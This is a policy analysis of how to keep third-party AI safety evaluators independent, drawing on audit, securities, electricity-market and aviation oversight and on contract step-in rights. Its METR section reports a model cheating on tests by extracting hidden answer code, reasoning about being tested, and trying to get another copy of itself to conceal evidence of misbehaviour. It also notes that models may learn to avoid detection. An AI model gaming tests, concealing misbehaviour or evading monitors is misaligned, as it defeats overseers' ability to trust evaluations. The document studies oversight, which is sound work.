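The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit most of Britain's largest companies, but they earn more from consulting, tax and other advice. An audit partner who challenges a company's accounts may upset a potential buyer of that advice, and the firm's leaders may care more about the faster-growing advisory business. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, MPs and regulators pressed for the firms to separate audit from advice.

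The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, introduced "operational separation" in 2020. The audit practice stays inside the firm but has its own oversight, accounts and pay rules, so this too is functional separation. The FRC's *Operational Separation* (2024) sets out how it works.

Each firm has an audit board. Its chair and most of its members must be independent of the firm and of the companies it audits. At least one must have no other role overseeing the firm. The firm's senior partner still appoints the head of audit but must consult the board, which can object. The board can also seek the head's removal, but the rules do not let it dismiss the head directly.

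A committee made up only of these outsiders oversees audit partners' pay and promotion. Pay must mainly reward good work and leadership, and be reduced for poor work. The firm cannot reward anyone in the audit practice for passing sales to its consultants.

Under the transfer rules, an audit practice that needs a tax or valuation specialist from elsewhere in the firm must pay a market price. Neither side may persistently subsidise the other, because an audit practice supported by consulting profits would depend on the consultants. At least 75% of the practice's revenue must come from audits, and its staff must spend most of their time in the practice. But the firm can still lend them to other departments or promote audit partners to firm-wide jobs, so an auditor who hopes to run the whole firm has a reason to care what the consultants think.

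Each firm publishes a separate profit and loss account for audit, and a named senior manager confirms to the FRC each year that the firm has followed the rules. All four firms met the 2024 deadline, according to FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024).

The firms separated the two businesses voluntarily. The government had promised a stronger regulator with the power to design and enforce the separation, and a reserve power to split the firms fully, but CPIA (2026), an audit policy group, reports that ministers have abandoned both plans. The FRC can publish criticism and use its other powers over auditors, but it has no specific law to invoke if a firm reunites the two businesses.

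Audits show signs of improvement. FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2025* (2025) says that quality has improved since 2018 and welcomes operational separation, among other changes. FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) describes quality as broadly stable across the market, with sustained improvement at the largest firms, but says that audits are not yet consistently good. Of the 116 audits the FRC inspected, 79% needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier, according to CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026).

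Separation should not get all the credit for the improvement. The measurements start in 2018, two years before separation began, and the firms were also adopting a new quality-management standard and responding to tougher supervision. Smaller audit firms, which did not have to separate, get worse results, but many have less experience auditing large companies and the FRC has supervised them less closely.

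Even with the new boards and pay rules, inspectors still find problems where an auditor has to use judgement and challenge the company, for example over how much an asset is worth. These remaining weaknesses are the ones that matter most for an AI evaluator. They may persist because the company being audited still pays for the audit, which operational separation doesn't change, or because such judgements are difficult.

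### Exchanges that police their own traders

In the United States, stock exchanges and associations of brokers have long regulated their own members, under the SEC's supervision. They know the business well, but they also need their members' money and goodwill. Over about a decade, three reorganisations tried to address this conflict of interest, each in response to a different problem.

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) ran the Nasdaq market and disciplined its dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept a wider gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices, at investors' expense. A committee led by the former senator Warren Rudman recommended separating regulation from the market, and in 1996 NASD moved its regulatory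 work into a subsidiary, NASD Regulation.

That August, the SEC reported that NASD had failed to police its market properly and that dealers had too much influence over the organization. NASD agreed to fill at least half the seats on its boards with people from outside the industry and to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years. The new subsidiary gave the regulators their own management, but NASD still owned both the subsidiary and Nasdaq. It began selling Nasdaq in 2000 and finished in 2006.

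The New York Stock Exchange had a similar conflict. In 2005 the SEC found that the exchange had failed to stop its specialists, who managed trading in particular shares, from putting their own trades ahead of customers'. The exchange's chairman, Dick Grasso, had also received about $140 million in pay, approved by a board that included heads of firms he regulated. He resigned in September 2003, five months after helping to announce the research settlement.

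The New York Stock Exchange first made its chief regulator answerable to independent directors. When it became a profit-making company in 2006, it moved regulation into a nonprofit subsidiary, NYSE Regulation, most of whose directors did not sit on the parent's board. This was meant to ensure that shareholders' interest in trading revenue did not weaken enforcement.

The third reorganisation had the more practical aim of reducing duplicate regulation. Many brokers belonged to both NASD and the NYSE, so they had to follow two rulebooks and deal with two sets of inspectors. In 2007 the two bodies merged their regulation of brokers into FINRA. FINRA belongs to neither exchange, although the brokers it regulates pay its fees and hold some of the seats on its board.

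Exchanges can also hire FINRA to watch trading for them. The NYSE did so in 2010, then took much of the work back for its own staff when the contract ended in 2016. The exchange whose market FINRA was watching had the power to replace it, not the investors who relied on its surveillance. An AI developer that could end its evaluator's contract could also give the work to its own staff.

Nobody has a good measure of whether these changes improved the regulators' decisions. Fines, for example, could rise because of more misconduct, better detection or a harsher policy. The subsidiary arrangement did not last at either organisation. NASD eventually gave up the market, and the NYSE gave up regulating brokers.

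### An electricity monitor leaves the company

PJM Interconnection runs the power grid and wholesale electricity market for all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Its market monitor looks for power companies that use their dominance to push up prices. The monitor also reports on flaws in PJM's rules, so part of the job is to criticise the organisation that pays for it. Until 2008, PJM employed the monitor, an economist called Joseph Bowring, along with his team.

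In April 2007 Bowring told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the market, that PJM's managers had interfered with his work, including by ordering changes to a report. PJM denied that it had compromised his independence. State regulators and large customers filed complaints with FERC, and the parties settled that December. Bowring and his team moved to a new company, Monitoring Analytics, which took over the monitoring in August 2008 on a six-year contract that PJM has since renewed.

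PJM still pays for the monitoring, through a charge on companies that use its market. Its board can propose to end the monitoring firm's contract early, but the regulator, FERC, has to approve. This protection is unusually strong, because PJM cannot dismiss the firm over an unwelcome report without first explaining its decision to FERC.

In October 2008 FERC also set rules for the monitors of all the grid operators it regulates. A monitor must answer to the operator's board rather than its managers, and must have access to the operator's data and staff. The operator may not alter the monitor's reports. FERC did not require every operator to use an outside firm, so it evidently thought these protections could work for an internal monitor too.

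Monitoring Analytics has opposed PJM publicly. In 2019 it complained to FERC that PJM's limit on certain power companies' bids was too high to stop them from overcharging, and FERC agreed in 2021. This is a better sign of independence than a clean compliance report, because the monitor risked a conflict with the organisation paying it and the regulator accepted its argument. The complaint doesn't prove that the move improved the monitor's judgement, because the same man led the work before and after, and his criticism as an employee had started the dispute.

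Leaving PJM did not cost the team its access either, because FERC's rules guaranteed it the data.

### Boeing's in-house inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some manufacturers' employees do part of the work. Since 2009 Boeing has had a unit for this, known as an Organization Designation Authorization, whose members decide whether parts of a design comply with safety rules. Under an older system, the FAA appointed such engineers individually and they reported to FAA specialists, whereas Boeing selected the unit's members and its managers supervised them.

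This unit is probably the closest match to an AI developer's internal evaluators. Its members have technical knowledge that the regulator lacks, work near the designers and depend on the company for their careers. When they act for the FAA, they may have to delay a product their employer badly wants to sell.

Boeing was under particular pressure with the 737 MAX because its rival Airbus was already selling a more efficient aircraft. One of the new planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

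The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the final report of its investigation in September 2020. The committee had obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, when the plane was being certified. Of the unit's members who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures measure perceptions, so they do not show that 39% of the unit's findings were wrong. But they gave Boeing good reason to doubt that its safety staff would tell it everything.

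The committee also found that at least four members of the unit knew about a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. None of the four told the FAA, perhaps because they were afraid to or didn't think it was their job.

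More FAA control might not have solved this. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers gave way to Boeing's objections and overruled their own specialists, even though the FAA is a public body separate from the company.

In December 2020, after two crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the people Boeing selects to judge its aircraft and prohibited the company from interfering with their work. An expert panel set up under the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and left less room for interference. But the panel also found that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members, particularly through salary and the rankings used to decide who is laid off.

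### Who controls the judges?

The table compares the arrangements after each reform, except for Boeing, where it describes the system under which the 737 MAX was certified.

| | Appointment | Pay | Publication | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street analysts | The bank, without its bankers | The bank, without its bankers' input | Analysts issue ratings, and the bank publishes past ones | The bank |
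| Big Four auditors | The firm, though the audit board can object to the head of audit | Outside non-executives oversee partners' pay | Auditors sign a public opinion | The firm, though the audit board can seek the head's removal |
| FINRA | Its own board | Its own board | FINRA publishes its disciplinary decisions | Exchanges can end their surveillance contracts |
| PJM's monitor | PJM hires the firm, which chooses its own staff | The firm, from a charge on market users | The monitor, and PJM may not alter its reports | PJM's board, with FERC's approval |
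| Boeing's unit before 2020 | Boeing, under FAA oversight | Boeing | Findings go to the FAA, not the public | Boeing |

The evidence is strongest for control over pay. Bias fell at the banks that stopped bankers from influencing analysts' pay, and Boeing's staff felt pressure where the company controlled their pay. But the banks outside the settlement also had limits on pay and stayed biased, so a pay rule probably needs someone to check compliance and impose a serious penalty for violations.

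There is less direct evidence about the effect of publication. The banks' published track records let outsiders check how ratings had turned out, but the settlement introduced them alongside its other changes, so their separate effect is hard to identify. PJM's monitor can publish its criticism without PJM's consent, which at least lets FERC and the public hear it. At Boeing, the simulator result stayed inside the company. For an AI evaluator, a right to publish would be most useful if it also covered serious concerns that never became a formal finding.

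The cases provide very little evidence about appointments, because no study separates the effect of who chose the head of a unit from the effects of pay, supervision and punishment. The same is true of dismissal, although PJM's arrangement is easy to copy. The developer could pay the evaluator but need an outside body's consent to remove it.

The research settlement is the only case with a convincing measure of bias, because many analysts rated the same shares. Researchers could compare a bank's rating with the median even when nobody knew what the shares were worth, although the median could also be biased, since the typical analyst in 1999 was too optimistic. Using this method for AI models would require several evaluators to assess the same model separately. It would show which evaluators were unusually lenient towards a developer, but not whether all of them had missed the same hazard.

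In all of these cases, the people who relied on a judgement had no power to dismiss whoever made it. Investors could ignore an analyst but not remove one, and airlines could not replace Boeing's inspectors. The closest equivalent was the consultant who chose independent research for a bank's customers, but it was much easier for him to switch suppliers than to tell which ones were good.

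## What are replacement and step-in rights, and who would hold them over an AI evaluator?

Buyers of an essential service often reserve the right to take it over, or give it to another supplier, if the original supplier fails. They tend not to use this right when the service is complicated, because taking over is expensive and risky. It is also unclear who would hold such a right over an AI evaluator. Business users, cloud providers and insurers usually have no contract with the evaluator. The developer often does, but it is the company being evaluated. A government could give itself the right by law, but anyone else would need an agreement that the developer had signed.

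### From complaint to takeover

The UK government publishes a standard contract for complex services, mainly those worth more than £20 million. The edition for its housing ministry, MHCLG's *Model Services Contract*, shows how the rights work together.

A supplier that commits a serious but fixable breach must tell the buyer within three working days of noticing it. The buyer can also raise the problem itself. The supplier then has ten working days to propose a plan for fixing it, including an analysis of the cause, even if it denies responsibility. If the buyer reasonably rejects the plan, the supplier gets five more working days to revise it. The buyer normally cannot terminate without giving the supplier this chance to cure the breach. Once the buyer accepts a plan, it can terminate over that breach only if the supplier fails to carry out the plan or commits one of the graver breaches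 that justify termination on their own.

For more serious problems, the buyer can require a "remedial adviser", an outsider who works alongside the supplier's staff, gathers information and recommends changes. The supplier must pay for the adviser and provide the access they need. In return, the buyer usually gives up its right to terminate the contract over the same problem for 60 working days. This might suit AI evaluation better than a full takeover, since an experienced outsider could watch an evaluator at work and report to its customers without repeating every test.

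Step-in goes further by letting the buyer take control of services, after sending a notice that states which ones, why, from what date and for how long. The buyer can do the work itself or bring in a third party, whom the supplier can require to sign a confidentiality undertaking. It keeps paying the supplier, minus the cost of the takeover. To hand the work back, the buyer sends a step-out notice. The supplier must then submit a plan at least 20 working days before it resumes the service, so even a brief step-in lasts about a month. The buyer cannot step in over a failure it caused.

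If the buyer terminates instead, it needs a successor and the old supplier's help. The guidance to the UK Government's *Model Services Contract* (2025) tells buyers to have an exit plan within three months of the start, update it at least yearly, and cover emergencies as well as an orderly end. The supplier must keep a register of the assets and subcontracts the service depends on. It must also provide information for a new tender and, if asked, help with the transfer for up to 24 months after its service ends. It may not discourage its staff from moving to the successor or entice them back within a year.

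The guidance warns that a supplier's cooperation will probably depend on why the contract is ending. An evaluator replaced for being too lenient would have little reason to give its successor extra help, and much of what its staff knew about a model might not be written down.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for technology services that support their critical or important functions. They must test these plans and identify alternatives, and their contracts must provide for a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service. Customers of an AI evaluator could ask to test their exit plans in a similar way, for example by having a second evaluator repeat one evaluation each year using only the first evaluator's records.

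### Why holders hesitate

In a private finance initiative (PFI) project, a company set up for the purpose builds and runs a facility such as a hospital for a public authority, largely with borrowed money. The authority has a contract with this project company, but not automatically with its lenders or with the subcontractors who clean and maintain the building. "Direct agreements" provide these missing contracts. They let the lenders step in to rescue the project before the authority terminates it, and may let the authority take over the subcontracts. AI customers would need similar agreements, because they too depend on a firm they did not hire, in their case the evaluator.

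NISTA, the UK's infrastructure authority, says in *Navigating the risks of PFI project distress* (2024) that public authorities often do not use these step-in rights. One reason is that an authority cannot take over a subcontract until the lenders have decided whether to do so themselves.

The other reason is the risk of liability. Under a template for lenders' agreements from the UK government's purchasing agency, GCA, for example, whoever steps in takes on the supplier's rights and, jointly with the supplier, its liabilities from that date. A substitute who took over a half-finished AI evaluation on these terms could share liability for a missed hazard. A US federal discussion draft, which Kalkar and colleagues summarise, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would make it easier to recruit a substitute but remove one reason for the substitute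 to be careful.

Termination is no more attractive. NISTA says it is generally a last resort, and warns that litigation can take several years and cost millions of pounds even on smaller projects. The two sides may disagree about who was at fault. For instance, if an authority withholds payments for poor service and the project company then goes bankrupt, each can blame the other.

The rights may be valuable even if they are rarely used. NISTA's *PFI Project Distress Summary* points out that serious disputes are the exception, so most authorities may never have needed to step in. Some suppliers may also have behaved better because they knew the buyer could step in. But the right deters a supplier less if the supplier knows that the buyer fears the cost of using it.

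Buyers also struggle to find out whether they have grounds to act. In a survey for the UK National Audit Office's *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end*, about 35% of authorities with Private Finance Initiative (PFI) contracts said they lacked sufficient access rights to monitor maintenance. Of those that had asked for information, a fifth said their requests were ignored or denied. These authorities had contracts and were dealing with buildings. An AI customer would probably find it harder, because it would need information about tests on a model it could not yet use.

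The British government has been more willing to step in on the railways. The Railways Act 1993 requires it to keep trains running when a private operator's contract ends without a replacement, which it does through a state-owned "operator of last resort". The government took over the East Coast line in 2018, Northern in 2020, Southeastern in 2021 and TransPennine Express in 2023.

Taking over the train service was easier than taking over an AI evaluation would be. The government already had a standby company, most of the staff and trains stayed in place, and nobody needed the old operator's permission to use the track. Passengers could also see when trains were late or cancelled, which put pressure on ministers to act.

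### Who could hold the rights over an evaluator?

The developer is the only party that already deals directly with the evaluator. It can see the model, the test results and its own internal messages about both, and it wants to release on time. It can usually stop inviting an evaluator whenever it likes, so its power to replace one should be limited rather than expanded. Meta's power is limited in this way over its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove posts. Meta funds the board through a trust, and Kalkar and colleagues report that a separate group of trustees must consent before a member's contract ends. A developer could accept the same rule for the head of its evaluation affiliate.

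Business users see much less. They know how a model behaves in their own products and can read what the developer publishes, but rarely have the internal information behind it. Public bodies can be in the same position. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its own automated system. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency could not provide it credibly, completely and on time.

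A business user mainly wants a service that keeps working and does not embarrass it. Its contract is with the developer or a reseller. GitLab's *AI Continuity Plan* describes what the company does if an AI vendor changes its terms in a way that harms customers, for example by training on their content. GitLab considers switching off the affected feature, tests the quality and performance of an alternative model on a small scale, and redirects its traffic. It has built a software layer to make switching easier, and gives its customers 30 days' notice of a new vendor. A company that can change models this easily may not think it worth fighting over who evaluates them.

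Its legal position would also be weak. English law allows a contract to give enforceable rights to outsiders, but MHCLG's contract gives them very few. Most of the outsiders it names need the buyer's consent to enforce their rights, and the two parties can cancel those rights without asking them. If a developer and its evaluator used similar terms, they could promise customers a replacement right and later delete it.

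Cloud providers host models and sell access to them, so they can see how heavily customers use a model and may notice some kinds of abuse. They also have contracts with developers, and a large provider has bargaining power because it could refuse to offer a model until a credible evaluator had tested it. But providers earn money from each sale, and some own part of the company they would be overseeing. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

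Insurers have a better financial reason to want accurate evaluations, because they pay when an insured hazard causes a loss. They see claims and whatever their policyholders disclose. But they don't pay for losses above the policy limit or for excluded hazards, so an excluded catastrophe could matter less to them than many small failures. They contract with policyholders, not evaluators, although they could make cover conditional on using an evaluator they trust. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluations done for insurance should give each party only the findings relevant to its own system and responsibilities. Those findings might be enough for an insurer to price a policy, but probably not to judge the evaluator.

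Governments could obtain these rights by contract when they buy AI, with more leverage than most companies have, or create them by law without anyone's consent. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can order a regulated firm to undergo a review by an independent "skilled person" and make the firm pay. Kalkar and colleagues propose a version for AI, in which a panel of evaluators with no role in the original work examines a disputed finding. A reserve funded by companies would pay for the review, and neither those companies nor the original evaluator could veto it.

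A panel like this would give many of the benefits of step-in without anyone having to take over the evaluator's job. Of these holders, only a government could claim to act for people who never bought the model but might suffer from its misuse. But governments want their AI industries to succeed, and their priorities can change after an election.

### How scattered users could act together

A business user is unlikely to use a replacement right alone. It would have to hire experts and perhaps lawyers, and risk its relationship with the developer, while every other user benefited for free. The evaluator also could not work for thousands of customers who each had a right to interrupt it.

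Large projects often have several lenders, so lenders have already dealt with this problem. Under Britain's subsidy contracts for low-carbon electricity, for example, lenders can act through an agent or trustee, who exercises the rights on their instructions, according to LCCC's *Direct Agreement Guidance for CFD Generators* (2018). The contracts also exclude a generator's affiliates from the definition of a lender, so a generator cannot acquire lenders' rights through a sister company.

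AI customers could likewise appoint a trustee, who would sign an agreement with the developer and the evaluator on their behalf. Customers would find it harder than lenders do to decide how to instruct the trustee. A bank's share of a loan is an obvious measure of its stake, but AI customers have no equivalent. If votes depended on spending, a few large companies and cloud providers would control the outcome. If every customer had one vote, the developer's friends and rivals could sign up cheaply to gain votes.

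A small committee elected by type of customer would avoid the worst problems of both. It could have nine seats, with four for business users, two for insurers, two for public bodies and one for cloud providers. Members with a financial interest in the developer or a competitor could speak but not vote. A temporary step-in would need five votes, and permanently replacing the evaluator would need six, including at least one from each of three groups. This would be far quicker than the chain of councils that ICANN's domain operators would need to replace PTI, but would still give a cautious minority some protection against a rash decision.

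The committee would need a budget for at least one technical adviser. A levy on developers could pay for it, provided that someone else set the amount and collected the money.

### What a substitute needs on the first day

A step-in notice only gives a substitute evaluator permission to start. To do useful work, the substitute would need at least six things, most of them controlled by the developer or the evaluator it was replacing.

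| Needed on the first day | Who controls it | What could be ready in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model, its safeguards and the relevant staff | Developer | An access agreement that covers any approved substitute |
| Test sets and scoring methods | Outgoing evaluator | A sealed, up-to-date copy held by the trustee, with a licence to use it |
| Secure computing | Developer, if the work is on site | Reserved machines and enough computing power to run the tests |
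| Cleared staff | Developer, which vets visitors | A reserve team that has already passed the checks |
| Records of the work so far | Both | A test plan written before the work starts, and a log of every change |
| Permission to publish | Developer | Publication terms that carry over to the substitute |

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers and embedded evaluators agree on access, security, independence and legal protections beforehand, and that the developer appoint a liaison to coordinate the work. But an agreement with one evaluator does not automatically cover its replacement. The developer would have to promise the same terms to an organisation it had not yet met, or the replacement would have to come from a list the developer had approved. An approved list is more realistic, but the developer could leave strict evaluators off it.

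The trustee would have to keep the outgoing evaluator's test sets secret, because a developer that obtained a copy could train the model to pass them. A substitute evaluator that used only those tests would probably miss whatever the first evaluator had missed, so it should add some of its own.

### Are there enough evaluators?

The Australian Department of Finance's *Step-in Rights* says that government buyers may want a step-in clause if they need the service at all times, cannot manage the risk of interruption in another way and could get the service from another supplier. UK PFI contracts have a similar condition for retendering after a supplier defaults. Under NISTA's guidance, retendering is usually an option only if someone can show that there is a "liquid market", and the two sides may disagree about whether there is.

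Either condition would be hard to meet in AI evaluation. Andrew Freedman estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, but they specialise. A group that tests biological knowledge cannot take over an investigation of whether a model deceives its supervisors. OpenAI gave each of its four embedded evaluators a different subject, so none of them is an obvious replacement for another.

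The groups are also small and busy. METR already has six people at Anthropic and two assessments planned at OpenAI. Lending another six to an urgent step-in would take more than a tenth of its staff, many of whom presumably do other jobs.

Conflicts of interest further reduce the supply of qualified evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors, and they would exclude anyone who holds shares in the company under evaluation or whose immediate family does. Developers may also refuse evaluators who are working for a rival. Customers have no established certificate to help them tell a competent newcomer from an incompetent one, because no institutions exist yet to certify AI evaluators.

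The supply of evaluators should grow, because Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend heavily on embedded evaluation and a Connecticut pilot programme can approve up to five verification organisations. But new firms need time to learn the work, and Accenture's commercial ties would make it an awkward replacement for an evaluator accused of being too close to Anthropic.

In other industries, a successor often keeps the old supplier's expertise by taking on its staff. That would make less sense for an AI evaluator if customers distrusted the staff's judgement. The bias that remained on Wall Street after the 2003 settlement came from analysts who had worked there before it.

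For now, customers could probably replace an evaluator on one narrow subject, given a few months, but they could not count on replacing a whole evaluation team at short notice. The practical alternative is to have a second evaluator working at the same developer all the time. That would cost more, but the second evaluator's staff would already have clearance and know the systems if they had to take over.

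### Three weeks before a release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on a Monday three weeks from now, and its affiliate is doing the safety evaluation. Both companies have signed an agreement with the trustee for the nine-member committee, on terms adapted from the UK contract, but nobody has arranged a standby evaluator.

On Monday, day 1, the affiliate publishes a progress report. The affiliate has dropped a set of planned tests of whether the model can evade the developer's monitoring system. The committee's technical adviser notices this, and the trustee notifies the affiliate of a breach.

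The affiliate replies on day 2 that the developer never gave it access to the monitoring system. If the contract copied the UK terms without adapting them, this could prevent step-in, because those terms bar step-in over a failure that the buyer caused, and the developer is buying the evaluation. Suppose the drafters anticipated this and made obstruction by the developer a reason for step-in instead.

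The committee meets on day 3 and votes on day 4. The cloud provider's representative cannot vote, because her company owns shares in the developer. Three of the four business users oppose the step-in, since their companies have products ready to launch on the new model. The other five members vote in favour, which is just enough to approve it. On Friday, day 5, the trustee serves the notice.

Termination would have been too slow. The affiliate could have taken until day 15 to submit its plan for fixing the breach. If the committee had rejected it that day, the revised plan would have been due on day 22, the day of the release.

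On Monday, day 8, the trustee starts calling evaluators. The first has nobody free, and the developer objects to the second because it has a team inside a rival developer. The third can send three people on Wednesday, day 10. They sign confidentiality agreements that morning, and the developer begins its background checks. On day 12 the affiliate hands over its test scripts but withholds its notes on earlier results because they contain the developer's secrets.

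Two of the three evaluators have clearance by Monday, day 15. They receive laptops and can send the model questions, as any paying customer could. They still cannot see the monitoring system, because the developer's security team has not approved it. The trustee takes the dispute to an arbitrator, who orders the developer to open the system on Thursday, day 18.

That leaves two working days. On day 19 the substitute reports that it has too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should be free to make this finding, so that a company cannot get a favourable result by withholding information. The report may embarrass the developer, but the agreement does not require a delay, and the developer releases the model on day 22.

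Most of the delay came from finding a team and getting it access. If a standby evaluator, cleared staff and access terms had been arranged in advance, the work could have begun on day 8, leaving ten working days. AEF-1, the voluntary evaluation standard, says an independent evaluation often needs 20. Ten might still be enough for a narrow question, though METR's one-person pilot at Anthropic took three weeks.

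To be sure of enough time, the committee would need a right to postpone the release. The agreement could give a substitute 20 working days from when it received full access, so that any obstruction by the developer would delay the developer's own launch. The developer's board might keep the power to release early if it published its reasons. If customers could use the right as often as they liked, a group of them could threaten a delay to get better prices. Developers would probably refuse such a clause unless a law required it or a very large customer insisted on it.

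A step-in that came too late for this release could still help with the next. Under the UK terms, the affiliate could not resume the work until at least 20 working days after submitting its plan. The substitute could use that time to finish testing the monitoring system while the developer trained or updated another version of the model.

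## Can the threat of replacement work when failures are rarely seen?

The threat of replacement can keep an evaluator careful only if customers discover enough of its mistakes and act on them. Customers would probably discover few of the mistakes an evaluator makes about AI models. A calculation shows how quickly the threat weakens as more mistakes stay hidden. Events in 2026 also suggest that an evaluator can keep its clients even after a serious failure becomes public.

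### Services that buyers cannot judge

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect a search good, such as clothes, before paying, and can judge an experience good, such as wine, once they have tried it (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even after receiving it. After a repair, for example, a driver knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed all the new parts. The expert often knows more than the customer both before and after the sale (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020). Safety evaluation is largely a credence good because customers can check that an evaluator ran its tests but not that it reached the right conclusion.

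The usual reason to trust a seller is that it would lose future business by cheating. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made this argument in 1981. If customers pay somewhat more than good work costs, the seller expects a profit on every future sale, and loses that profit when customers find out that it has done poor work. It will do good work as long as those future profits are worth more than the money it could save by cheating now.

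The threat of replacement works well for experience goods such as wine, because customers can judge them after using them. It works less well for credence goods, which customers cannot assess before or after buying them. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models a competitive market for such goods and finds no equilibrium without fraud, meaning that some sellers would always gain by cheating. This result is theoretical, and experiments and field studies are a better guide to how real sellers behave. It also concerns deliberate fraud, whereas an evaluator may only be careless. But the problem is the same, because customers cannot punish poor work that they don't know about.

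### Why a missed hazard can stay hidden

A dangerous model does no harm until somebody misuses it or it ends up in a situation where its flaw matters. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might be sold for a year and then withdrawn without anyone having tried. The evaluator that passed it would have made a serious mistake that never appeared in its record.

If an attack did happen, it might come long after the evaluation, when the developer might have changed the model and its safeguards several times. The attacker might also have used other models and textbooks. Investigators would therefore struggle to trace the harm to the evaluator's mistake.

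Another expert might spot the mistake sooner by checking the evaluator's work, but confidentiality often prevents this. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR (2026) writes that it understood the review to be about confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI could still have legally blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on similar terms.

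Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents and told METR about them. But METR said it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. So customers who see fewer problems in each new report cannot be sure that the models are getting safer.

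An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and object to a harmless model. If the developer then holds the model back, nobody learns whether it would have caused harm. But customers notice the delay, so a strict evaluator will hear complaints about it and can rarely prove that it prevented harm.

### One test, three results

Even experts who have the test data can disagree about what it means. METR had trouble with a single model, and Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told KPBS that results can vary for more reasons as a test widens from one model to a system and then to several AI agents working together.

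METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts. METR found this hard to estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because it detected more cheating, meaning exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method, than with any other public model it had tested using the same software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

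METR normally counts an attempt that involves cheating as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates to nearly seven full-time working weeks.

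The model would rank below Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had reached at least 16 hours, on the lowest figure and far above it on the highest. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a few results can change an estimate in this range. METR considered none of its three figures robust.

METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had given it. The conclusion may well be right, and METR was unusually open about how uncertain the measurement was. But a customer would have struggled to judge METR's work by its result, because an equally careful evaluator could have chosen another scoring rule and published a very different number. METR also believes the wording of prompts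 and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

Suppose that GPT-5.6 Sol later turned out to be much more capable than METR thought. Customers with a right to replace METR for poor work would then have to decide whether it had been careless or had made a reasonable choice with bad data. An arbitrator might not be able to tell either, whereas the regional internet registries can prove that an ICANN update was late by comparing two dates.

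### How much profit keeps an evaluator careful?

Klein and Leffler's argument can be turned into a rough test of when the threat of replacement works. Suppose that an evaluator chooses each year between careful work and cheaper, careless work, and that customers replace it whenever one of its missed hazards comes to light. Its choice then depends on five quantities:

- v is the yearly profit from keeping the contract.
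- c is the amount it saves each year by being careless.
- d is the discount factor, which measures how much next year's money is worth today. If d is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.
- f is the yearly chance that customers replace it when it is careful.
- q is the yearly chance that customers replace it when it is careless.

A careful evaluator earns v this year and keeps the contract next year with probability 1 − f. If V is the total value of the contract to the evaluator, then V = v + d(1 − f)V, which gives V = v / (1 − d + df).

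A careless year saves c, but raises the chance of losing the contract by q − f. Since the loss would begin next year, its expected cost today is d(q − f)V. Care pays if this cost is at least as large as c, which means:

**v/c ≥ (1 − d + df) / (d(q − f))**

The ratio v/c is the profit from the contract divided by the saving from carelessness. When few mistakes are discovered, customers rarely replace either careful or careless evaluators, so q − f is small and the contract has to be very profitable to make care worthwhile.

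Nobody has measured these quantities for AI evaluators, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose that d is 0.9 and that the evaluator tests one hazardous model a year, missing 5% of hazardous models if it is careful and 20% if it is careless. If half of the misses eventually surface, f is 0.025 and q is 0.10, and the yearly profit must be at least 1.8 times the saving. If only a tenth surface, the profit must be at least 7.7 times the saving.

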